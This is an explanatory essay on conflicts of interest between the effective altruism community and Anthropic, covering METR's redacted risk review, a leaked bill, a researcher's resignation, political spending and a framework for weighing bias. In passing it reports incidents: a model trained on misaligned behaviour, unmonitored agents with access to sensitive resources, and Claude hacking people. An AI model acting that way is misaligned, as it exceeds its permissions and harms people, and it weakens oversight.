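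The November reports weaken the first of these objections, since METR contradicted Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company, but they support the other two. The investigation took about half a year's work for one person, at a company with more than 5,000 employees. Although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the removals, so readers know there was more evidence but can't use it to judge whether METR was too harsh or too kind.

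In most of these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but criticized the reasoning behind it. An impartial reviewer would do that if the models were not yet very dangerous, but an unconsciously lenient one might do the same. The leniency would be more likely to show once a model was dangerous enough that an unfavorable review would keep Anthropic from selling it.

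### The leaked bill

In mid-October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates immediately objected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had praised the company on other occasions, was among the harshest critics. He thought the draft was stronger in some ways than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

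Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked the company to put ideas it had advocated for months into legislative language. He said that only a small number of congressional offices had received the draft and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Some of Amodei's newest proposals, such as ways for the whole industry to slow down, were not yet ready to become law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that everyone in Congress understands a circulated bill as a request, and that by asking for so little, the company had shown what it would settle for.

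Nathan Calvin, another safety advocate, then added the bill to a longer list of complaints and asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. The criticism came quickly and had some effect, as Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Amodei also answered Calvin himself and at length, so the company evidently cared what these critics thought.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven social media posts. He had spent three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself beyond human control. According to the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw the posts within two days. Mills (2026) reported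 in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. By most accounts, the shares would have become his to keep about two months later.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction this decade at more than 10%. It also reported that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building more powerful models.

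Hubinger's reply shows that an employee with a salary at stake can say alarming things about the company to a huge audience. It is weaker evidence that employees can oppose what the company does. Amodei also says that AI may be catastrophic, so employees could agree with Coxon about the danger without disagreeing with the chief executive. Coxon, who disagreed with Amodei about whether to continue, had left the company.

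Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked to build human-level AI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the press had the story wrong. He held that Coxon was a committed believer in AI doom before he took up his work, and had not become alarmed because of it. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures. He had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and he hoped to write for the public about where AI was heading. Goertzel concluded that Coxon had chosen his moment with the help of a network skilled at getting attention.

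Some of Goertzel's details are second-hand. The scholarship figure comes from another organisation's reading of Good Ventures' filings, and he described the exact amount as online gossip. Even if every detail is right, they show only that Coxon had earlier ties and a strong opinion, not that there was a coordinated campaign or that Coxon's warning was false.

If Goertzel's account is correct, it is evidence against capture, because someone who had taken money from the foundation of one of Anthropic's early investors went on to attack Anthropic before an enormous audience. Giving up shares just before a stock market listing also signals sincerity at a financial cost, as frugality once did, though nobody has published how much Coxon's shares were worth. One resignation is weak evidence about the thousands of other employees, who may agree with the company, hope to improve it, or be waiting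 for their own shares.

### Soares and the broken alliance

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published his criticism, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), on the day of the listing. He started from what the leaders of AI companies say themselves. They admit that superintelligent machines might well destroy humanity, but justify building them by saying that they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors.

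Soares did not claim to know whether that could ever be right, but he argued that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race. He thought Anthropic's leaders were not doing this and were evasive in public. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei turned to Coxon and insisted that Anthropic had not been Coxon's main worry. Coxon denied this almost immediately.

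The argument is effective because it doesn't depend on Soares's own very pessimistic view of AI. A reader who accepts only what Amodei has said can still ask why Amodei doesn't say it more plainly and more often. Anthropic could answer that he tried to change the circumstances two months earlier, when he called for the industry to slow down. The disagreement would then be over how much more he could do.

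Others made the break more public. Nolan quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more powerful AI without human help. The day before, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and campaigners had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suited it. Soares, Elmore and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, signed it. The centre also signed, as it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

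The statement is only partial evidence about effective altruism. More than a dozen of its roughly 90 named signatories run or work for AI safety groups, including MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, but many of the others are academics and writers from unrelated fields. The list also includes a co-founder of the rival company xAI and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, who presumably had other reasons to dislike Anthropic. No signatory listed an affiliation with Coefficient Giving, the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Redwood Research or METR. People there may have disagreed with the statement, thought that a grantmaker or evaluator should not sign petitions, or wanted to stay on good terms with the company.

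The harshest critics, Soares and Elmore, also had the least money to lose by attacking Anthropic. Good Ventures had already stopped funding groups like MIRI, and Transformer had expected Anthropic's staff to give little to MIRI or PauseAI. Soares and Elmore's frankness therefore can't show how a group that hopes for large gifts will behave.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is the most detailed recent critique, and it begins with the best case for Anthropic. CA23 inferred that the company means to build the most capable AI it can control before anyone else does, pause to spend its lead on safety research, and then use the results to finish the job. In the strategy's favour, CA23 wrote that few others have any complete plan, that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's, and that its commercial success gives it influence over policy and competitors' safety practices.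 CA23 still thought the strategy deeply flawed, in part because Anthropic's lead would probably be less than a month, and it could pause for only that long before its rivals caught up.

### Signs that people have made allowances

The February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy is the most serious case. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped that commitment. Some people in the safety field had defended or joined the company partly because of such promises.

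Karnofsky, who led the work on the revision, favours safety measures that don't slow down the company that adopts them. The reasoning is that if one careful company stops while others continue, less careful people will still build the most dangerous systems. Amodei has said the company needed the flexibility. The obvious reply is that the old commitment was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when keeping it became difficult. Outsiders can rely much less on a promise that the company can revise at that point, even if the revision is wise.

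Karnofsky also saw Anthropic's employees as possible major donors to its outside reviewers, although an auditor would have to refuse such gifts from a client's staff. The argument against pausing unilaterally is old, and people with no shares in Anthropic also make it, so it would be wrong to conclude that his job or his marriage changed his mind about commitments. But he co-founded the movement's main grantmaker and then rewrote the Anthropic policy that some of its grantees assess, which means that many of the people best qualified to object have known him for years.

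Critics objected to the revision. Calvin put it on his list, and the signatories of the November statement accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its pledges. But we can't tell whether effective altruists went easier on Anthropic without knowing how they would have reacted if OpenAI had made the same change. Nobody has tested this, though it would be simple to show people the two policies without the company's name and ask what they think.

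Career advice is a second sign. According to Goertzel, 80,000 Hours has for years told ambitious young people to take jobs at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and change them from within. Goertzel is a hostile source, but the advice is given openly, and Anthropic's recruiters could find willing applicants at the movement's conferences. One safety researcher has written that being especially critical of Anthropic was a mistake, and that people who insist on making AI more powerful should at least do it there. The researcher cited the company's safety teams and the sacrifices it had made to show its concern, and did not mention donations.

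Advice like this does not prove favouritism. Someone who sincerely believes that careful people make an AI company safer would give it even if Anthropic's staff donated nothing. If Goertzel is right about Coxon's motives, the same advice produced one of the company's most prominent opponents. The danger grows as more people follow the advice, because each person who takes a job at Anthropic leaves behind friends and former colleagues who then have a personal reason to think well of the company.

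The tone of debate is harder to assess. Nick Laing's complaint that forum users give almost no weight to conflicts of interest matches some of what happened in late 2025, when a critic posted a long case that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The critic accused its leaders of breaking or quietly weakening commitments, misleading staff and others, and lobbying against strong regulation. The critic argued that if leaders can revise their own promises, outsiders need someone with the power to hold them to account. The share structure at the listing does not meet that demand, since Mowshowitz thinks it lets founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

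Much of the discussion that followed was about the critic. A prominent commenter objected that "untrustworthy" was too vague a charge without a standard or a comparison with other companies, and that the critic had made careless accusations before. The commenter also said that outsiders underestimate how much a company's leaders have to handle at once. Other readers answered that whether Anthropic had broken its word did not depend on the critic's motives or manners. The request for a clear standard was fair, because a list of faults can make any large organisation look dishonest. But people ended up spending their time on how to criticise Anthropic properly, and less of it on whether the criticisms were true. Bias towards Anthropic can't easily explain the commenter's objections, since the commenter disclosed that about two-thirds of their wealth was in shares of OpenAI, Anthropic's main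 competitor.

### Anthropic's answer

Amodei gave the fullest defence in his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He called Calvin's criticism honest and constructive, and said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day. He argued that many of Calvin's complaints were really about the company's basic strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise standards throughout the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed, and Amodei says he has found that this works far better when the company is at the front of the industry.

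| What Calvin complained of | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, heavy spending to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called on the industry to slow down |
| The revised Responsible Scaling Policy, and a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used inside the company | The company needed flexibility |
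| A letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude hacked people, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei also listed decisions that he said had lost the company money or political goodwill. Anthropic supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and asked for a stronger version than the one that passed. It strictly limited what its models will do in biology, delayed the release of a powerful model, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies and backed controls on chip exports. He thought these decisions far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepted that they had hurt the company and that none was a cynical scheme, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

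Anthropic has also given its critics much of their material. METR described its access in the autumn as unprecedented, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the company credit for allowing the investigation, although he wanted fewer redactions. Anthropic's August risk report covers several of the company's failures, which Mowshowitz went through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and an incident in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted only flattering reviews would not publish this. But a company can also gain trust by admitting many small failures while still deciding which large ones to redact.

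Mowshowitz traced most of these disputes to a disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe. If the dangers are serious but careful engineering can deal with them, then Anthropic is roughly the company people should want, and its faults are fixable. If the problem is far harder than that, being more careful than OpenAI is nowhere near enough. Effective altruists who take the first view will judge Anthropic more gently than those who take the second, even with no financial motive. A person's verdict on the company is therefore poor evidence of bias unless one also knows how hard they think the problem is, and whether they thought so before they had friends or money at stake.

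### What nobody has measured

Repeated surveys of how much effective altruists trust Anthropic could help to separate these explanations, but none seems to have been published. The EA Survey, which has tracked their donations and careers for years, could include the question. To be informative, it would also need to cover trust in other AI companies and record who works at one, holds shares in one or hopes for a grant from its staff. A fall in trust in Anthropic alone would suggest that members were responding to its conduct. If trust stayed high only among those with something to gain, that would support the fear of bias, although people who trust the company are also more likely to have joined it.

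Votes on posts are weak evidence of whether the community has gone easier on Anthropic. Soares's post had 35 points on the forum LessWrong and CA23's had 111, so some readers there welcomed criticism of Anthropic. But readers also vote for clear writing and new information, not only for conclusions they like, and voters are not a random sample of any group.

Counting published criticism has a worse problem, because the total can rise even as a larger share of critics keep silent. Suppose that in one year 20 people with ties to the company have a serious criticism, and 8 of them drop it for fear of losing a job or a grant. Readers see 12 criticisms. The next year the company gives more cause for complaint, so 40 people have a serious criticism, but 24 hold back. Readers see 16 and conclude that the community has become bolder, although the share who stayed silent has risen from 40% to 60%.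 The same could have happened in the autumn of 2026, when the leaked bill and the faster research gave people much more to criticise.

Some restraint is hard to detect from published writing. Carlsmith disclosed that he had shown his post about joining Anthropic to the communications staff of both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy before publishing it. The post was still very critical, so any effect was probably small, and many employers expect this courtesy. Most people who do the same never mention it, and someone who decides not to publish after such a conversation has no post in which to disclose it.

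The events of 2026 are also limited evidence because employees can't transfer most of their shares until spring 2027, so almost no organisation yet depends on their gifts. Some people may already have softened what they wrote in the hope of receiving money, but it is easier to risk a possible gift than funding that already pays staff salaries. METR will be less exposed to this pressure than most, since it refuses some donations connected with AI companies. Better evidence would come from any organisation that criticised Anthropic in 2026 and later accepts large gifts from its staff, because readers could compare what it wrote before and after.

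## What does political spending add to the concern?

Political spending puts the movement's reputation at risk as well as its judgement. Anthropic and its staff have given about $45 million to political groups and candidates, mostly ones that favour stricter AI rules, and effective altruists outside the company support many of the same candidates. Voters and legislators may therefore see the movement's advice on AI as lobbying for Anthropic. Members disagree about whether the spending works, whether it is fair, and whether it ties the movement to one company's commercial interests.

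### How the money reaches politics

Anthropic gave Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence the election of any candidate. But Public First Action works alongside several super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. These include Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Public First.

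The restriction may matter less than it appears to. Suppose a group has $30 million and plans to spend $10 million on education and $20 million on elections. If a donor gives it $20 million for education only, the group can move its own $10 million to elections and still double its education budget. According to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether it did this.

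Employees' gifts are easier to trace. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, lists $5.29 million from the company's staff.

| Recipient | From Anthropic's staff | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | $3.15 million | Campaign independently of candidates |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC for Alex Bores | $790,000 | Campaign independently of Bores |
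| Campaigns of Bores, Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel and Valerie Foushee | $674,562 | Spend it as the candidate chooses |
| AnthroPAC, the company's staff-funded committee | $360,074 | Give limited sums to candidates of either party |
| Other committees and campaigns | About $310,000 | Varies |

In March, Transformer counted $401,250 for the same four campaigns, so that figure has since risen by about two-thirds. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and he and five employees gave more than three-quarters of the $5.29 million total.

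Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that about 70 Anthropic employees had made political donations by the end of March, averaging more than $12,500 each. An individual can give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and many of the employees gave the maximum. Campaigns value these direct donations because they can spend them on staff or rallies, whereas a super PAC has to guess what would help.

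Transformer suggested that effective altruism might partly explain the scale of the giving. Staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours also donated to Bores and Wiener. One AI safety researcher said on the EA Forum that he had given $129,000, more than his 2025 income, to the two candidates and related causes. An Anthropic spokesperson said that its employees donate as private citizens.

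The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Yet Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, found that industry super PACs had spent less on races up to 6 November ($27.9 million) than safety groups and populist opponents of the industry combined ($44.4 million).

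### How the candidates fared

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores, a state legislator, was the main author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future more than $8.1 million against him, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the law and also campaigned on AI safety. The industry therefore defeated Bores but got another supporter of the law, while Bores's supporters had spent heavily on a race against a rival who largely agreed with him about AI.

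Wiener, who had written California's AI safety law, won a House seat in San Francisco in November, and Rutinel won one in Colorado. Gage lists four Democrats and five Republicans backed by the Public First network in the general election. All four Democrats won, and four of the Republicans lost. Leading the Future backed Republicans in its three biggest competitive races and lost all three, including a South Carolina Senate race in which it and an allied group spent $4.8 million. In Florida, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

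These results seem to reflect a Democratic landslide much more than voters' views on AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that had chosen its candidates by party alone would have had a similar record. Overall win rates are even less informative. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC could advertise a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

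Political spending can also influence legislators it never targets. If a senator drops a bill because she fears an industry group might spend millions against her, the group has succeeded without winning a race. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November, and thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But he did not think AI had decided most people's votes. If he is right, safety groups may benefit from an election that their spending did little to change.

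### The Carrick Flynn campaign

Effective altruists had tried to elect a candidate before. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention, ran in a Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon in May 2022. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support him, far more than usual for a first-time candidate in a House primary. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas.

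In his unpublished draft from that period, Rowe wrote that the effort was badly thought out and seemed "one negative news article away" from ruining the movement's public reputation. He also saw it as a sign that the movement's values were slipping. He said he felt more disconnected from effective altruism than ever, although he still shared the values of the people making the decisions.

When most of the money behind a candidate comes from one billionaire, voters reasonably wonder what the billionaire wants, and the candidate has to spend time answering questions about him. Flynn's supporters also tied the movement's first prominent political effort to a donor whose company, FTX, collapsed six months later. Nobody has separated the damage the campaign did from the much greater damage of the FTX fraud, so Rowe's warning about the campaign is hard to test.

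Bores was a stronger candidate than Flynn, with many individual contributors and a legislative record on the issue his donors cared about. But opponents again used the size of the outside spending against the candidate, and some accused Bores of being beholden to billionaires. Billionaires on the other side were also paying to defeat him.

### Did the search for influence create enemies?

In his May 2026 essay, Rowe called the current political spending "immense" and "undemocratic". He wrote that he had no idea whether it was good or bad, but it unsettled him. He also noted that opponents of AI safety were spending more.

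Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that those opponents probably existed because the AI safety community had sought power. He had no inside information and inferred this from their choice of targets. Even people who argue in bad faith don't pick targets at random, he wrote, so there must be a reason they focus much more on effective altruists than on people who work on AI ethics issues such as algorithmic discrimination. He also asked why SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill on the safety of advanced AI, had caused such a fight when far more burdensome AI bills had gone almost unnoticed.

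Mike Levine answered that industry groups attack effective altruists because they think it will help them win. He thought companies with money at stake and people who dislike any regulation were always likely to resist, and that the movement's influence merely caused them to organise. He objected that Shah's account treats an unregulated industry as the natural state and any attempt to oversee it as aggression.

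Other members offered explanations between these two. Linch thought the industry would have pursued the same aims anyway, but that the movement's past conduct made it a convenient target, much as a politician's scandals give opponents material without causing their opposition. Tobias Häberli suggested that safety advocates are attacked because legislators listen to them. He expected opponents to target any group whose ideas were catching on, whether or not it had behaved badly, and pointed out that SB 1047 had gone through the ordinary democratic process.

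Shah rejected the comparison with politicians because elections always produce opponents, whereas he was asking why a conflict had begun at all. He also withdrew the word "undemocratic", which he had copied from Rowe. He said he sought influence himself and didn't think it was wrong, but he considered the movement naive about how to seek it.

The timing partly supports each side. Fortune (2026) traced AI companies' serious involvement in elections to the fight over SB 1047 in 2024. Leading the Future began in August 2025, six months before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action, so that gift can't have provoked it. But safety advocates' earlier work for regulation may have provoked it. If proposing a law counts as making enemies, the movement could have avoided making enemies only by giving up on regulation. Shah's criticism is more useful if it concerns avoidable choices, such as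 relying on a few very rich donors or building influence in private.

Other industries provide some support for Levine, since they evidently spend on politics without effective altruists provoking them. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate because the Democrat favoured stricter rules for it, and oil and drug companies have funded campaigns for decades. The Manhattan primary fits Shah's view a little better, since KERA News (2026) reported that Lasher attracted far less industry hostility than Bores despite having co-sponsored the same law. The industry may have opposed Bores because of his allies, but it may also have done so because he was the bill's main author and public face.

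### Whether the spending is fair

A campaign can be effective and still give a few people too much power. Very few Americans could give $1 million to a super PAC, as Amodei did, and nobody outside the companies could match the largest donors' combined spending. The same objection applies equally to Leading the Future, and anyone who thinks it is wrong for Brockman to buy advertisements against Bores needs a reason to accept $15 million of advertisements supporting Bores.

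The usual reason given for the spending is self-defence. If only one side spends, legislators learn that supporting regulation is dangerous and opposing it is safe. This is a good argument for answering an attack, but a weaker one for spending nearly twice as much as the attacker in the same race. Spending in self-defence also doesn't make the contest more open to people without money.

Openness about donors and aims would remove part of the objection. Employees' gifts to candidates, which the law caps, do well on openness because the public can look up anyone who gives over $200. Super PACs also report their donors, but their advertisements may hide what those donors want. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, described two advertisements from the same industry network. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's political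 movement, and the other called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Viewers would not have learned from either slogan that AI regulation was at stake. Public First's network also has a separate arm for each party, so it faces the same temptation to hide its aims.

Levine and Häberli are right that citizens may openly organise, donate and lobby for what they believe. Public First Action falls short of that openness because it keeps its donors private, although Anthropic announced its own gifts.

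### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics outside the movement accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants to shape its industry's rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made this charge in October 2025, saying that the company was spreading fear to obtain regulations that would harm start-ups. According to Gage, the backers of Leading the Future also believe that regulation protects established companies.

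If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million loses a quarter. The large company could therefore support the rule and still gain an advantage over its smaller competitors.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among a small group of AI companies and investors that gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies. The centre, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, objects to a company having so much say over its own regulation, even if the rules it favours are sensible.

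Anthropic responded to the charge of self-interest when it announced its first gift. It wrote that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That would exempt start-ups, which removes most of the advantage in the example above. In July it added that governments should eventually be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which could include Anthropic's own.

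The best reply to this concern is that employees of Anthropic's competitors have also funded supporters of stricter AI rules. Mission Local reported that OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in support of Wiener, although OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said employees of OpenAI and Google had also donated to Public First Action. They would have little reason to donate if stricter rules mainly served Anthropic. Many of these donors probably share a sincere belief that advanced AI is dangerous.

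Anthropic may sincerely believe in the policies it supports and still benefit from them commercially. It also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Both policies would hold back Chinese competitors. Many people with no stake in the company support them on national security grounds, so Anthropic's support does not prove what its motives are, but critics can fairly point out that these policies would help its business. When the company's draft bill leaked in October, safety advocates found that it would require less than they wanted.

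The movement's reputation is most exposed during disagreements like this. While Anthropic and safety groups want the same law, their alliance does the movement little harm beyond raising some suspicion. When they differ, a legislator who has seen the same people fund Public First, AI safety research and the same candidates may assume that the movement shares the company's position. A forum commenter whom Transformer quoted warned that critics could easily portray groups that take this money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Public First Action is particularly open to the accusation because about 40% of its known money, including a July gift, came from Anthropic. It had raised just over $80 million by the end of June, before that gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

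Greg Colbourn wrote in reply to Rowe that he no longer considered himself an effective altruist, because he did not want to associate with the movement while its money and power favoured Anthropic.

Staff gave their $5.29 million before they could sell most of their shares. That sum is only about one four-thousandth of the value of the stock they have pledged to charity. American law bars charities and donor-advised funds from supporting candidates, so most of the pledged shares can't go to campaigns. But well before the 2028 elections, employees will be able to sell the shares they keep, or give them to advocacy groups without paying tax on the gains. Leading the Future ended the midterms with just over $20 million unspent and has said it will be back in 2028.

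## How can a community assess and manage conflicts of interest around AI companies?

A community can manage these conflicts by asking, for each judgement, who makes it, what they could gain or lose by it, and who else could check it. If the tie is small and the work is easy to check, disclosure is enough. An organisation that relies heavily on gifts from a company's staff should find other funding before it judges that company, or leave the judgement to someone else. Several organisations close to effective altruism already have such rules. METR's are among the strictest, and it has tightened them over time.

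### Assessing a conflict

The assessment has five steps:

1. Name the judgement. Nobody can settle whether a researcher is "too close to Anthropic", but her employer can decide whether she should lead its review of Anthropic's latest safety claims.
2. List the financial and personal ties of everyone who can influence that judgement.
3. Estimate how much each tie matters by comparing it with the person's wealth or the organisation's budget.
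4. Ask how much discretion the judgement leaves, and who could check it.
5. Choose the least costly remedy that would let a sceptical outsider rely on the result.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a useful model for listing ties. Staff who investigate grants must list family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and sources of financial support if these might overlap with their grants. They update the list at least once a year. Coefficient never penalises them for disclosing too much, but may treat a failure to disclose as a performance problem. People who judge AI companies should also list benefits they only expect, such as a job they hope to apply for or a donation they have already counted as income in next year's budget.

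It helps to compare a person's financial stake with their total wealth. Suppose two researchers each own $300,000 of Anthropic shares, but one has $6 million in all and the other has $400,000. If a critical report cut the share price by a tenth, each would lose $30,000, which is 0.5% of the richer researcher's wealth and 7.5% of the poorer one's. For an organisation, the useful figures are the fraction of its budget that comes from one source and how many months it could operate without that money. Friendships can't be measured this way, so it is better to ask how an unwelcome verdict would affect them. A reviewer who shares a house with two Anthropic employees, for example, would have to keep living with them after criticising the company.

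The amount of judgment a review requires can matter more than the size of the reviewer's tie to the company. An Anthropic employee could safely check whether the company had published a report by its deadline, because anyone can look up the date. But whether the risk from a model is "very low" is a matter of opinion, and reviewers sometimes base that opinion on evidence the public may not see.

How to manage a conflict also depends on whether it is ongoing. The 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's policy separated one-off conflicts, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend an event, from continuing ones, such as a staff member's spouse being an executive at a grantee. The staff member can resolve the first by repaying the cost, but the second requires a standing arrangement for who makes decisions about the grantee.

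### Does it matter who is speaking?

People in the movement disagree about whether conflicts of interest should be raised in a debate. Nick Laing, commenting on Rowe's essay, wrote that forum users tell him to "just argue the object point", meaning the merits. Tristan Katz guessed that these users were reacting against people who refuse to listen to anyone linked to a certain group. Dan Pandori liked arguments on the merits, but thought it was sometimes useful to point out who was making them.

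Laing wanted readers to somewhat discount the opinions of people with a stake in the matter, but he also addressed the arguments themselves. He found Karnofsky's defence of the revised Responsible Scaling Policy less compelling than Karnofsky's usual arguments, and he was convinced by a critic's case against the revision. Ben West gave an example of bias unrelated to money. He said it would be very easy for him to ignore the possibility that nematodes are conscious, and that this makes it harder to think clearly about animals.

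Readers can judge an argument on its merits alone when they can check all of it. If an employee points out a bug in some code, her shares in the company don't affect whether the bug exists. But most arguments about Anthropic rely partly on the speaker's judgement, private knowledge or choice of facts. A speaker with a conflict of interest can say only true things and still leave out a fact that would change the conclusion, and readers won't notice the omission by checking what was said.

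A hypothetical example shows how much a speaker's interest should count. Suppose a reader thinks a new safety policy is equally likely to be sound or bad, and an Anthropic employee who has studied it says it is sound. If people in her position approve 95% of sound policies and 60% of bad ones, then given 100 policies of each kind, 95 of their 155 approvals would be right. Her approval should therefore raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 61%. An independent reviewer who approves 90% of sound policies and 20% of bad ones would be right in 90 of 110 approvals, so that reviewer's approval should raise the reader's confidence to 82%.

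The employee's criticism is much more informative than her praise. She would reject 5 of the sound policies and 40 of the bad ones, so a policy she rejects has an 89% chance of being bad. The reviewer would reject 10 sound policies and 80 bad ones, so the chance is the same for a policy the reviewer rejects.

| | Anthropic employee | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a sound policy | 95% | 90% |
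| Approves a bad policy | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that a policy is sound, once approved | 61% | 82% |
| Chance that a policy is bad, once rejected | 89% | 89% |

Her criticism carries as much weight as the reviewer's because she rarely rejects a sound policy. The two figures match exactly only because of the rates in this example. If she rejected 10% of sound policies, hers would fall to 80%. The reasoning also assumes that her criticism is unwelcome to the people she depends on. A general warning about AI's dangers would not meet that condition at Anthropic.

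The same arithmetic applies to the company's opponents. A campaigner whose donors expect alarm might condemn 95% of bad policies and 60% of sound ones. Her condemnation would raise a reader's confidence that a policy was bad from 50% to only 61%, but her approval would be strong evidence that it was sound.

Agreement among several insiders is weaker evidence than it seems. If three employees had each formed an opinion independently, their approvals would raise the reader's confidence to 80%. Colleagues who talk every day and own shares in the same company probably did not form their opinions independently, and in the extreme case their three approvals are no stronger evidence than one.

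Nobody has measured these rates for real people, so readers have to guess how much to discount a person's approval. The person's record is a reasonable place to start. Someone who has publicly opposed the company's decisions several times probably approves fewer bad policies than a colleague who never has.

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict of interest, but only if it comes in time. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, built a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath to test AI models. OpenAI funded the work and was the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch AI has since admitted that it was wrong to disclose the funding only to contributors who asked, and that OpenAI's access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Those scores may still have been accurate.

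Epoch AI responded by promising to disclose such arrangements without being asked and to keep ownership of its future tests. It gets most of its funding from grants and donations but still has contracts with large AI companies, including Google. Its *Our Funding* names its collaborators and states that it receives money from large AI labs.

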